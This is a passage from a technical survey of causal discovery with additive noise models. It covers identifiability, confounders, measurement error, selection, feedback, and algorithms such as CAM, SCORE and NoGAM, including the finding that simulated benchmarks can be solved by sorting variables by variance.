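| Example | ANM | Post-nonlinear | Location-scale | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | X → Y | X → Y | Both | Both |
| Cube root | W → Y | Both | W → Y | Both |
| Multiplicative, Gaussian logarithms | Neither | Both | Both | Both |

A wider model class is more likely to contain the true mechanism, but also a model that fits in the wrong direction. Sun and Schulte note that the reverse of an ANM often has the form of a location-scale model. A researcher who switches to location-scale models to allow for varying noise may therefore lose the asymmetry that would have identified the cause in additive data. If every function is allowed, both directions always fit. Xi and colleagues conclude that a model class should be flexible, "though not infinitely so".

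Bayesian model selection restricts the model more gradually. It assigns prior probabilities to the possible functions and distributions in each direction, averages the likelihood over them, and compares the two averages. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023), by Dhir and colleagues, applies this approach to cause-effect pairs. Both directions may reproduce the data, but one that requires a precise match between the cause and the mechanism usually gets a lower average.

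This makes the assumption about coincidences explicit but still relies on it. In the triangular example, a prior that treats the distribution of Y and the spread of X as unrelated would favour X as the cause, even if Y were the cause. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, distinguish this kind of support, which depends on the specified models and priors, from a guarantee about how often a method is wrong.

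### Using data from several environments

We can also collect data under different conditions instead of restricting the mechanism further. In the earlier Gaussian tie, Y = 2X + N, the regression slopes were 2 from X to Y and 0.4 from Y to X. Suppose a second environment has the same mechanism, but the standard deviation of X is 2 instead of 1 and that of N is 3 instead of 1. The slope from X to Y is still 2, but the slope from Y to X falls to 8/25 = 0.32. If we know that only the noise levels changed, Y cannot be the cause. This works only if the two standard deviations change by different factors, since doubling both would leave both slopes the same.

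*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) extends this idea to nonlinear mechanisms. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, no confounders and an invertible mapping from the noise terms to the observed variables. Under these assumptions, the whole graph is identifiable from a base environment and two more with sufficiently different noise levels, regardless of the number of variables.

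The proof compares the curvature of the log density across environments at the point where every noise term equals its mean. Part of this curvature comes from the unknown mechanism and is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's curvature from another's removes it. Two such differences, which require three environments, are enough to recover which noise terms affect which variables.

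Montagna tested the result on simulated pairs, with 2,000 observations per environment and 50 repetitions per setting. One mechanism was X₂ = S₁² arctan(S₂) + S₂³, where S₁ is the cause and S₂ the noise, which is neither a post-nonlinear nor a location-scale model. With three environments, the average structural Hamming distance was close to zero for this mechanism, two others outside those classes, and linear Gaussian data. Adding more environments did not noticeably help. The method also recovered the causal order in linear Gaussian graphs of up to 50 variables, but it struggled with larger nonlinear graphs, and Montagna limited the nonlinear experiments to five variables.

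## Hidden common causes, omitted steps, selection and measurement error

Recorded data can violate the additive noise model even when every mechanism in the system has additive noise. This happens when the dataset lacks something, such as a step between cause and effect, a common cause, some of the cases, or the exact values of a variable. Sometimes neither direction fits, which a careful analyst can notice, but sometimes the wrong direction fits well and the residuals show no sign of a problem.

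### An omitted step

Suppose X affects Z only through M, and both steps have additive noise:

M = X + N₁ and Z = M³ + N₂,

where X, N₁ and N₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If nobody recorded M, we have to work with

Z = (X + N₁)³ + N₂ = X³ + 3X²N₁ + 3XN₁² + N₁³ + N₂.

X now multiplies N₁, so the variance of Z depends on X and equals 9x⁴ + 36x² + 16 when X = x. The noise is therefore not additive in the relationship from X to Z, although it is additive in each of the two steps.

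| Value of X | Variance of Z | Value of Z | Variance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 61 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 304 | 8 | 0.50 |

The backward model, from Z to X, is almost additive. X and M are jointly Gaussian, so X equals M/2 plus independent noise with variance 0.5, and Z determines M closely except near zero. The spread of X therefore hardly changes with Z, and RESIT would choose Z as the cause. Testing each direction separately helps little, because a few hundred observations are often too few to reveal such a small change in spread.

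An omitted step does no harm if the effect depends linearly on the missing variable. If M = f(X) + N₁ and Z = aM + N₂, then Z = af(X) + (aN₁ + N₂), which is an ANM. Problems arise when a nonlinear function is applied after noise has entered. The post-nonlinear model would cover the example above if N₂ were zero, but it doesn't cover chains with noise at both steps.

### Cascade models

Cai, Qiao and colleagues (2019) object in *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models* that indirect nonlinear relationships seem ubiquitous in practice. The objection is hard to dismiss because most causes act through unrecorded steps. For instance, altitude affects temperature partly through air pressure.

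Their reply is to model the missing steps. In a cascade additive noise model, each step from X to Y has additive noise, but only X and Y appear in the data. Combining the steps gives

Y = f(X, N) + ε,

where N collects the noise from the hidden steps and ε is the noise of the last one. A neural network guesses N from each observed pair, and a second network predicts Y from X and the guessed N. Together they give a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The method chooses the number of hidden noise terms on held-out data, fits both directions, and picks the one with the higher bound. If the two bounds are nearly equal, it gives no answer.

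Cai and colleagues simulated chains with zero to five hidden steps, using 3,000 observations per pair and averaging results over 1,000 random pairs. With no hidden steps, the cascade method and the ordinary ANM method were both highly accurate. With more steps, the cascade method's accuracy stayed around 90%, while the other methods' accuracy fell quickly. An ANM method that required a p-value above 0.01 was close to guessing with even one hidden step.

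They also tried two real chains and hid the middle variable in each.

| Presumed chain | ANM p-value, forward | ANM p-value, backward | Cascade score, forward | Cascade score, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of day → temperature → electricity load | 0 | 0 | −2.62 | −2.67 |
| Hutchison → Cheung Kong → Sun Hung Kai (stock returns) | 0.006 | 0.29 | −2.49 | −2.51 |

The ANM method rejected both directions for electricity and accepted the wrong one for the stocks. The cascade method chose the presumed cause both times, by small margins. Neither example is a clean test. People use more electricity at certain hours whatever the temperature, so the hour also affects electricity use directly. The presumed direction between the first two stocks is based on Cheung Kong's ownership of about half of Hutchison, and news that moves the whole Hong Kong market would be a common cause of all three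 returns.

The theory is also weaker than for ANMs. Cai and colleagues derive the noise distribution that a backward cascade would need and argue that it rarely satisfies the required independence, but they do not count the exceptions as the 2008 theorem did. The model class is very wide because, as ε shrinks, the equation approaches Y = f(X, N), which can fit any joint distribution in both directions.

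### A barometer that seems to cause the wind

A hidden common cause can produce a convincing direction between two variables that do not affect each other. Let T be air pressure, X the reading of an accurate barometer and Y the wind speed, with Y = v(T) + N. Since X equals T, the data satisfy

Y = v(X) + N,

with N independent of X. This is an exact ANM from X to Y, and if v is curved, there is usually no ANM in the other direction. An ANM method therefore names the barometer as the cause of the wind. More data would only confirm the fit, although turning the needle by hand would not change the weather.

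The example depends on X having no noise of its own. If X and Y are both noisy effects of T, usually neither direction fits. Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, tried to use this to detect confounders. Their model, first presented in 2009, is

X = u(T) + N_X and Y = v(T) + N_Y,

with T and the two noise terms independent. Without noise, the points (X, Y) would lie on a curve, and T would say where on the curve each one is. The noise moves them off the curve horizontally and vertically. If u and v are invertible, we can rescale T so that X = T + N_X. Let w be the inverse of v. When the noise is small,

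Var(X | Y = y) ≈ Var(N_X) + w′(y)² · Var(N_Y).

Two points on the curve with different slopes are enough to separate the noise variances. Suppose the variance of X is 0.02 where w′ = 0.5 and 0.17 where w′ = 2. Then Var(N_X) + 0.25 · Var(N_Y) = 0.02 and Var(N_X) + 4 · Var(N_Y) = 0.17. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3.75 · Var(N_Y) = 0.15, so Var(N_Y) is 0.04 and Var(N_X) is 0.01. If the curve is a straight line, every point gives the same equation and we can't separate the variances.

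After scaling X and Y to variance 1, Janzing and colleagues infer that X causes Y if the variance of N_X is much smaller than that of N_Y, and that Y causes X if the variance of N_Y is much smaller. If neither variance is much smaller, they infer a confounder. They set no threshold for "much smaller", because no mathematical rule determines when a variable and a noisy record of it count as the same thing. Their rule also classifies the barometer as a cause, because its N_X is zero.

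The proof that the model is identifiable covers only a limit in which the noise is small compared with the bends of the curve and the density along the curve changes slowly. Janzing and colleagues conjecture that the result holds much more generally.

The algorithm fits a curve and then chooses a value of the hidden common cause T for each observation, minimizing the total HSIC among T and the two residuals. Assigning each point to the nearest place on the curve would make the residuals depend on T even when the model is correct. On 200 simulated observations with a confounder, the algorithm found a solution that passed all three independence tests, while a direct ANM from X to Y failed with a p-value of 0.0015. Passing is weak evidence, because the algorithm minimizes the same dependence that the tests measure and can adjust one value of T per observation.

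Janzing and colleagues took 150 real air pressure readings from two weather stations and treated time as the hidden common cause. This allowed a better check because the true order of the readings was known. Without seeing the times, the algorithm put the readings almost exactly in that order.

### Above chance with a confounder present

In one of the simulated sets that Mooij and colleagues used in 2014, every pair had a confounder that typically influenced X and Y as strongly as X influenced Y. The HSIC methods still scored well above chance.

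But X did cause Y in every one of these pairs, so the score measures how often the methods chose the right direction when there was one, not how often they would draw an arrow between two variables that share only a common cause. Mooij and colleagues caution that they do not claim the methods can distinguish a causal effect from confounding.

### Errors in the recorded values

When there are only two variables, the additive noise model still holds if the effect is measured with random error. If Y = f(X) + N and we record Y + E, the error E becomes part of the noise, though it makes the direction harder to detect.

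An error in measuring the cause breaks the independence between the residuals and the recorded cause in the true direction. Let Y = X² + N, where X and N are Gaussian with variance 1, and suppose we record X̃ = X + E, where E is Gaussian with variance 0.1. Observations with the same recorded value now have slightly different true values, and squaring magnifies these differences when X is far from zero. The variance of the residuals is 1.02 when X̃ = 0 and 2.2 when X̃ = 2. With enough data, a test rejects the true direction. Comparing the two directions still identifies the right cause, because the backward residuals depend much more strongly on Y, forming two clusters that move apart as Y increases.

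*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) explains why measurement error differs from ordinary noise. An unmodelled influence that raises the cause also changes the effect, but an error in measuring the cause does not. The recorded values usually don't cause one another, even if the quantities they measure do.

Measurement error is a form of hidden common cause, because the true X causes both its measured value X̃ and Y. Janzing and colleagues use this to justify their rule. If the error is small compared with the noise in Y, treating X̃ as X gives the right direction.

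A large error can reverse the answer. Suppose f is invertible and Y = f(X) with no noise. Then X̃ = f⁻¹(Y) + E, which is an exact ANM from the effect to the recorded cause. More generally, take any invertible f and suppose the records satisfy

X̃ = S + E and Ỹ = f(S) + N,

with S, E and N independent. S could be the true X, recorded with error E, which causes Y. Or f(S) could be the true Y, recorded with error N, which causes X. Or S could be a hidden variable that causes both. All three produce the same joint distribution, so the direction is not identifiable unless we know something about the size of the errors.

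In the linear case, the causal direction can be identified however large the measurement error is, provided the cause and the error are Gaussian but the noise is not. Let Y = aX + N, and let X̃ be the measured value of X. Regressing Y on X̃ leaves N plus a Gaussian part that is independent of X̃, so the forward model still holds. The backward model fails by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem because N is not Gaussian. If X is not Gaussian, the same theorem shows that the forward model fails as well. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) therefore warns that methods like LiNGAM will generally not find the correct direction.

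Most remedies so far assume linear relationships. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) links linear models that have measurement error to linear models that have hidden variables. *Likelihood-Free Overcomplete ICA and Applications in Causal Discovery* (2019) cites a proof that the causal structure is identifiable if the relationships are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, and proposes an algorithm for that setting. The three readings above show that these two conditions are not enough to identify the causal structure of a single pair when both variables have unknown errors.

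If we knew the error variances, we could subtract them from the observed variances. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) calls not knowing the error variances a main difficulty. An analyst can estimate them by measuring some cases twice, provided the errors in the two measurements are independent.

### How other variables can help

With more than two variables, a method can sometimes identify which pairs a hidden variable affects and leave only those undecided. Maeda and Shimizu (2021), in *Discovery of Causal Additive Models in the Presence of Unobserved Variables*, assume that every variable is a sum of functions of its direct causes, some of them hidden, plus its own noise. For each pair A and B, they regress both on various sets of the other variables and look for residuals that are independent of each other.

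If the residuals of A and B can be made independent without using either variable to predict the other, there is no direct link between A and B. If the residuals are independent only when A is among the predictors of B, A is a direct cause of B. If no choice of predictors makes the residuals independent, a hidden variable lies on a path between A and B, either as an omitted step or as part of a common-cause path. The output then joins the two variables with an undirected dashed line.

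Hidden variables are harder to handle in nonlinear models than in linear ones. Suppose an observed variable D affects A and B, each through its own hidden step. We can remove D's influence by regression if the model is linear, but not if it is nonlinear, because D's influence is then mixed with the noise of the hidden step, as with M in the first example.

Maeda and Shimizu prove that these rules avoid wrong arrows if the independence tests are always correct and residuals containing the same noise term are always dependent. The method would still fail on the barometer, which violates the requirement that every variable has its own noise. It would also fail on a barometer with very little noise in any sample of practical size.

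*Causal Additive Models with Unobserved Causal Paths and Backdoor Paths* (Pham, Maeda and Shimizu, 2025) shows how to resolve some of the dashed lines. In one example, A and C both cause B. One hidden variable affects A and C, and another affects C and B. Considered alone, the pair C and B remains undecided. But the rules identify A as a cause of B only when C is available as a predictor. C must therefore be a direct cause of A or B, and since A causes B, C is a cause of B in either case.

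The theorem requires only that suitable regression functions exist. Ordinary least squares may not find them, because it uses C as a proxy for the hidden variable that affects both C and B, and this can leave the residuals dependent on A.

Their other rule can handle omitted steps. Suppose we know that W causes X, and that W and Y are independent among cases with the same X. If Y caused X, or if X and Y shared a hidden cause, W and Y would usually be dependent among those cases, because fixing an effect usually makes its causes dependent. So if X and Y are an undecided pair, X must be a cause of Y. In the chain from X to Z with M missing, a recorded cause of X would be enough to find the direction, even though no ANM fits from X to Z.

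Ni also cites a 2024 result by Li and colleagues for nonlinear models in which confounding makes the Gaussian noise terms correlated. In these models, the graph is generally identifiable if the functions grow more slowly than a straight line.

### Selection

Selecting cases based on the effect can also make a dataset misleading. It is harmless to select on the cause alone because the relationship stays the same. For example, among weather stations above 1,000 metres, temperature still equals the same function of altitude plus the same noise.

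Selection alone can create an apparent causal direction. In the earlier Gaussian example, Y = 2X + N, both directions fit equally well until we keep only the cases with Y > 0. When X = 0, only cases with positive noise remain, so Y has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. When X = 2, almost every case remains, and the standard deviation is 1. The forward residuals now depend on X. But the selection does not change the distribution of X at any remaining value of Y, so the backward equation X = 0.4Y + M still holds exactly, with M independent of Y. An ANM method therefore returns Y as the cause. If we had selected on X instead, it would have returned X.

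Selection can even create a direction between unrelated variables. Let X and Y be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and suppose a case enters the dataset with probability exp(−(Y − X²)²/2), so cases with Y close to X² are the most likely to appear. Multiplying the original density by this probability and completing the square shows that the selected data satisfy

Y = X²/2 + N,

where N is Gaussian with variance ½ and independent of X. This is an identifiable ANM from X to Y. A selection rule of exactly this form would be a rare accident. With most rules that depend on both variables, neither direction fits, but RESIT would still name one.

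### Missing values

Many analysts delete every row with a missing entry before running a causal discovery method. This is a form of selection, and it distorts the residuals if the variables influence which entries are missing.

In *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data Settings*, Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) gave conditions under which a graph that is identifiable from complete data remains identifiable when some values are missing. There must be no unobserved confounders, no variable may directly cause its own values to be missing, and one missing entry must not cause another. These conditions apply to the graph of the variables themselves, and learning what causes the missing entries also requires a faithfulness assumption or a model, such as logistic regression, of how entries go missing.

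Their version of RESIT, m-RESIT, uses logistic regressions to estimate each row's probability of being complete, then weights each complete row by one over that probability. A row with a 25% chance of being complete counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar rows that the analyst had to delete. The remaining steps are the same as in RESIT, but with weighted regressions and a weighted measure of dependence.

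The simulations used 100 nonlinear graphs of each of two sizes. The small graphs had five variables, one with 30% of its values missing, and the large graphs had ten, three with missing values. On both sizes, m-RESIT had a significantly lower structural Hamming distance than RESIT with incomplete rows deleted. On small graphs with large samples, it was the best of all the methods tested. But its structural intervention distance was about the same as RESIT's, so it got more of the graph right without predicting the effects of interventions noticeably better. On large graphs with large samples, MissDAG did best.

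The condition that no variable causes its own missing values rules out some common situations, such as people with high incomes declining to report them. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of kinds of cases that are never complete. In the example with Y > 0, no remaining row could represent the cases with negative Y.

### Feedback

Two variables can also cause each other. Mooij and colleagues give the example of global temperature and sea ice: warming melts the ice, and the loss of ice causes more warming because ice reflects sunlight. Let

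X = 0.5Y + N_X and Y = 0.5X + N_Y,

and suppose that X and Y keep adjusting to each other until both equations hold. N_X raises X, which raises Y, so the noise in the equation for X is correlated with Y. If both noise terms have variance 1, regressing X on Y gives a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

If both noise terms are Gaussian, so are X and Y, and an ANM fits in both directions, which gives an analyst no sign of feedback. If either noise term is non-Gaussian, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem rules out a linear ANM in either direction. The correct result is then to reject both directions, but RESIT would still draw a single arrow.

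Nonlinear functions can make the feedback itself identifiable. According to Ni, Joris Mooij and colleagues proved in 2011 that a pair of equations

X = f(Y) + N_X and Y = g(X) + N_Y

with independent Gaussian noise is generally identifiable if the product f′(y)g′(x) always stays below some limit less than 1 in absolute value. This condition means that each trip around the loop shrinks a disturbance, so the system settles down. The theorem excludes straight lines and some other special families of functions.

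Fitting the two equations as separate regressions would be wrong, because each noise term is correlated with the predictor in its own equation. The joint density needs an extra factor:

p(x, y) = |1 − f′(y)g′(x)| · p₁(x − f(y)) · p₂(y − g(x)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of N_X and N_Y. Without feedback, one of the slopes is zero and the factor equals 1.

The 2011 theorem covers only two variables, and Ni notes that it does not extend to nonlinear feedback among three or more. The theorem also assumes that the noise terms are independent, which would not hold if there were a hidden common cause. An experiment avoids both problems for the effect it targets. If we set X ourselves, Y no longer influences X, and the response of Y shows g directly.

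## Larger graphs and what simulated tests reward

RESIT orders variables by removing one sink at a time, so a larger graph gives it more chances to make a mistake. If each removal had an independent 95% chance of being correct, RESIT would get the whole order right 49% of the time with 15 variables and 8% with 50. Early mistakes also lead to later ones. For example, if A causes both B and C and RESIT removes A first, A becomes a hidden common cause of B and C, and the remaining variables may no longer satisfy an additive noise model. The first removals are the hardest, because their tests involve the most variables.

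Like RESIT, later algorithms first order the variables and then delete unneeded arrows, but they use other criteria instead of independence tests. Researchers compared these algorithms mainly on simulated graphs, where simple sorting rules did surprisingly well.

### CAM: choosing an order by likelihood

Bühlmann, Peters and Ernest (2014), in *CAM*, made the problem easier with two assumptions. The noise is Gaussian, and each effect is a sum of separate functions of its causes:

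Xⱼ = Σₖ fⱼₖ(Xₖ) + Nⱼ.

This model is called a causal additive model, or CAM. It excludes interactions, such as an effect that depends on the product of two causes, so the regression only has to estimate functions of one variable. This takes far less data than estimating a general function of many variables.

To score an order, CAM regresses each variable on all the variables before it. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of the residuals of Xⱼ, the negative log-likelihood per observation is

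Σⱼ log σⱼ + constant,

so the best order has the smallest sum. With two variables, this is the Gaussian score described earlier.

Twenty variables have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so CAM searches greedily. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds the arrow that lowers the score most, skipping any that would create a loop. It stops when every pair of variables has an arrow between them, which fixes the order.

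In the earlier chain A → B → C, B = A² + N_B and C = B² + N_C. If A and both noise terms now have variance 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 111. Regressing C on B leaves only N_C, so the arrow B → C lowers the score by ½ log 111 = 2.35. The arrow A → C would lower it by 1.00 and A → B by 0.55. Arrows into A would not lower it, because the prediction for A is always zero. CAM therefore adds B → C first. After that, A → C no longer lowers the score, because B already explains everything about C except its noise. CAM adds A → B next, then A → C to complete the order.

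The final step deletes unnecessary arrows such as A → C. For each variable, CAM fits an additive regression on all the earlier variables and keeps only the predictors with a p-value of at most 0.001. This step tests whether a predictor improves the regression, whereas RESIT tests whether the residuals are independent. For large graphs, CAM also starts with a regression that limits each variable to ten possible causes, which lets the search handle a few thousand variables.

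Bühlmann and colleagues simulated sparse graphs with about one arrow per variable and drew 200 observations from each. With 10 variables, CAM had a lower structural Hamming distance (SHD) and structural intervention distance (SID) than RESIT, LiNGAM and PC. With 100 variables, RESIT took too long to run. With 1,000 variables, CAM's average SHD was 477, compared with 1,214 for PC. A graph with no arrows would have scored about 1,000, which is much worse than CAM but better than PC.

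Bühlmann and colleagues proved that CAM finds a correct order with enough data if its assumptions hold and all the functions are nonlinear. The proof also covers non-Gaussian noise, but only if the true order still has the best Gaussian score. They did not establish when this condition holds, and Schultheiss and Bühlmann later showed that it can fail even for two variables.

CAM performed fairly well despite interactions in sparse simulated graphs, where most variables have few causes, but did worse in dense ones. In 2025, Enouen and colleagues extended its greedy search to include interactions between chosen groups of causes. Their version did better than existing algorithms on simulated data with interactions, which most of those algorithms captured poorly. Enouen and colleagues attribute CAM's good results compared with more general methods partly to its greater statistical power.

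### Finding a sink from the log density

In *Score matching enables causal discovery of nonlinear additive noise models*, Rolland, Cevher and colleagues (2022) instead used the curvature of the log density to find sinks. Their algorithm is called SCORE.

Suppose Y = f(X) + N, where N is Gaussian with variance σ², and let ξ be the log density of X. The log of the joint density is

log p(x, y) = ξ(x) − (y − f(x))²/(2σ²) + constant.

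Differentiating twice with respect to y gives −1/σ², which is the same everywhere. Differentiating twice with respect to x gives

ξ″(x) − f′(x)²/σ² + (y − f(x)) f″(x)/σ².

The last term changes with y wherever f is curved. So if f is nonlinear, the second derivative is constant for the effect but not for the cause.

If Y = X² + N, with X and N Gaussian with variance 1, the second derivative of the log density is −1 in the y direction and −1 − 4X² + 2N in the x direction. Its variance across observations is 0 for Y and 36 for X, so SCORE correctly chooses Y as the sink. If f were a straight line and X were still Gaussian, both second derivatives would be constant, and SCORE could not identify the sink because of the same Gaussian tie as before.

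The argument works for any number of variables, provided every effect depends nonlinearly on each of its causes. A sink's second derivative is constant, while any other variable's includes a varying term from its effects. SCORE removes the variable whose second derivative varies least, estimates the derivatives again for the remaining variables, and repeats. It then uses CAM's method to delete unnecessary arrows.

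We do not have to estimate the density itself to find these derivatives. In one dimension, let s(x) be the slope of log p(x), which statisticians call the score. For any smooth function h that does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

E[h(X)s(X)] = −E[h′(X)].

We can estimate the right-hand side by averaging a known function over the data. Using many functions h gives linear equations for the values of s at the observations, and a similar identity gives the second derivatives. Rolland and colleagues choose the functions with a Gaussian kernel and add a penalty to stabilize the solution.

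The tests of SCORE used random graphs with nonlinear functions and Gaussian noise. The table gives averages over ten graphs of 20 variables. A misordered arrow is a true arrow that points backward in the estimated order, so no pruning method could recover it.

| Average number of true arrows | Method | Misordered arrows | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SCORE | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | CAM | 0.8 | 3.5 |
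| 20 | Sorting by variance | 3.7 | |
| 80 | SCORE | 3.1 | 47.5 |
| 80 | CAM | 13.6 | 54.2 |
| 80 | Sorting by variance | 18.3 | |

On the dense graphs, SCORE misordered about 3 of the 80 arrows, but its final graph had more than 47 errors, nearly all from the pruning step. SCORE ran in 33 seconds, compared with 313 for CAM.

Rolland and colleagues included variance sorting to check that their task was not trivial, and SCORE clearly beat it. But sorting by variance was much better than guessing, since a random order would get about 40 of the 80 arrows backwards.

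Ni points out that errors can accumulate in SCORE, as they can in RESIT, because SCORE removes each sink before it looks for the next.

### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

If the noise is not Gaussian, a sink's second derivative is no longer constant. NoGAM, which *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (2023) introduced, uses the first derivative instead. Let ν be the log density of the noise. In the two-variable model, the slope of the log density is ν′(y − f(x)) in the y direction and

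ξ′(x) − f′(x)ν′(y − f(x))

in the x direction. The slope for the sink depends only on its own noise, whatever the distribution of that noise.

NoGAM regresses each variable on all the others, as RESIT does, and keeps the residuals. It then predicts each variable's slope from that variable's residual. For a sink, the residual is the noise, so the prediction is perfect. In the example Y = X² + N, the mean squared error is therefore 0 for Y. The residual of X is X itself, and the slope for X is −X + 2XN, so the best prediction is −X and the mean squared error is 4. NoGAM removes the variable with the smallest error.

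RESIT tests each residual against a large group of variables, whereas NoGAM's final comparison involves only one residual and one slope at a time. However, NoGAM still has to estimate the slopes and the regressions from all the variables.

The paper tested NoGAM with beta, exponential, gamma, Gumbel, Laplace and Gaussian noise. On sparse graphs, NoGAM found better orders than CAM and SCORE with every non-Gaussian distribution, but the gap closed when the noise was Gaussian.

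### Sorting by variance

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that in many simulated benchmarks, the variances of the variables reveal their causal order. An effect's variance comes from both its causes and its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

They measured this pattern with varsortability, the share of cause-effect pairs, direct or indirect, in which the cause has the lower variance. A tie counts as half, and a pair joined by paths of several lengths counts once for each length. The value is 1 if variances always rise along the arrows, and 0.5 if they give no information about the arrows' direction.

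The main simulations used linear relationships, with coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value and noise standard deviations between 0.5 and 2. These ranges resemble common choices in the literature. The average varsortability was above 0.94.

Their baseline, *sortnregress*, sorts the variables by variance, regresses each on those before it, and drops weak predictors. On graphs of 50 variables and 1,000 observations, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimization. After Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to variance 1, *sortnregress* became equivalent to choosing a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse.

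NOTEARS minimizes the sum of squared errors, which favours graphs where variance increases from cause to effect. The earlier Gaussian example, Y = 2X + N, where the two directions tied, shows why. X has variance 1 and Y has variance 5. If X is the cause, the errors are X itself and the residual of Y, with a total variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If Y is the cause, the total is 5 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the criterion picks X. If X is recorded in units that make its values ten times larger, the totals become 100 + 1 = 101 and 5 + 20 = 25, and the criterion picks Y. With linear regression, the sum of squared errors always favours the variable with the lower variance as the cause.

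This would be a legitimate clue if we knew something about the noise variances. As Ni explains, a linear Gaussian graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. But changing the units of one variable can make the variances unequal, so the assumption makes sense only on a particular scale.

Variance also reveals the causal order in nonlinear simulations. Reisach and colleagues simulated nonlinear additive noise models with 1,000 observations and drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with higher variance. The table compares this rule with a random order. Scale-free graphs have a few variables with very many connections.

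| Type of graph | Varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, sparse | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Random, dense | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free, sparse | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free, dense | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

An algorithm for additive noise models could therefore score well on such data without using the asymmetry that the theory describes.

### A clue that survives rescaling

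Rescaling makes the variables' variances equal but does not remove everything that made them differ. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models*, studied R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains. If inherited variance grows along the arrows while the noise stays about the same size, noise makes up less and less of each variable's variance, so R² tends to rise. Changing the units does not affect R² because it is a ratio.

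For example, take a chain of four variables in which the first has variance 1 and each later one equals twice the previous one plus noise of variance 1.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 5 | 21 | 85 |
| R² | 0.800 | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.988 |

Sorting by R² gives the right order except that it swaps the last two variables. The fourth has a slightly lower R² than the third because it has no effect variable to help predict it. R²-sortability, defined like varsortability but with R² in place of the variance, is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

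Reisach and colleagues proved that the R² of the last variable in a chain approaches 1 as the chain grows, if the logarithm of the absolute coefficients is positive on average and the noise variances stay within fixed limits. Coefficients spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 meet the condition on coefficients because their average logarithm is about 0.15.

They then simulated 1,000 linear Gaussian graphs with 20 variables and 40 arrows, and rescaled all the data. This time they used coefficients between 0.5 and 1, which do not meet the condition, but R²-sortability was still often well above 0.5. When it was close to 1, sorting by R² and then regressing beat PC and did at least as well as FGES, a standard likelihood-based search. On scale-free graphs, it beat both methods at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability. Since there is no general way to identify a linear Gaussian graph in theory,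 the sorting rule succeeded because of how the researchers had drawn the coefficients.

These simulations may also put residual-based methods at a disadvantage. In the chain above, noise makes up only 1/85 of the variance of the last variable. Reisach and colleagues describe such relationships as nearly deterministic, and the earlier experiments on noise levels showed that very low noise makes the two directions hard to tell apart.

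### Which methods depend on the units

Changing a variable's units multiplies it by a constant. Unlike taking logarithms, this always leaves additive noise additive, but it can still change the output of some algorithms.

| Method | What it compares | Effect of changing one variable's units |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by variance, NOTEARS | Variances or squared errors | Can reverse the answer |
| Sorting by R² | Shares of explained variance | None |
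| CAM | Sums of log standard deviations | None, since every order's score shifts equally |
| DirectLiNGAM, RESIT | Dependence of residuals | None, if the dependence measure ignores units |
| SCORE, NoGAM | Derivatives of the log density | None with exact derivatives, but possible in a sample |

Reisach and colleagues did not expect DirectLiNGAM to depend on the variables' units, because it minimizes the dependence of residuals. The same reasoning applies to RESIT with two variables if the kernel widths adapt to the data. With several predictors, a single shared kernel width lets the variable with the largest values dominate the distances between observations. Standardizing the variables before using RESIT is therefore sensible, and it does not affect the additive noise model.

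SCORE is more sensitive to the scale of the variables than its theory suggests. Multiplying a variable by 10 divides its second derivative by 100 and the variance of that derivative by 10,000. In the example Y = X² + N, rescaling X this way would reduce its value from 36 to 0.0036. The exact value for Y is still zero, but an estimate from a sample could easily be larger than 0.0036, and SCORE would then remove X as the sink. Variables with large variances therefore tend to look like sinks. In simulations with high varsortability, this error would often favor the correct causal order.

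### Violating the assumptions on purpose

*Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods on more than 60,000 simulated datasets. The baseline was a nonlinear additive noise model with Gaussian noise. Each other scenario changed one feature of the baseline, and in one scenario observations depended on earlier ones. RESIT found the order of the variables in its usual way but used the pruning step from CAM, which most of the other methods also used.

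The table shows how well the methods recovered the causal order in the main experiments, which used dense graphs of 20 variables, 1,000 observations and 20 repetitions. DAS is a faster variant of SCORE.

| Violation | Simulation | Recovery of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounders | Each pair has a 20% chance of a hidden common cause | Reliable for SCORE, DAS and NoGAM only |
| Measurement error | Error variance is 80% of the variable's own | Only SCORE, DAS and NoGAM beat a random order |
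| Post-nonlinear mechanism | Each variable is the cube of a function plus noise | NoGAM beat a random order, and RESIT did better than in the baseline |
| Linear functions, non-Gaussian noise | Variables rescaled to equal variance | NoGAM was accurate, and the others did not clearly beat a random order |
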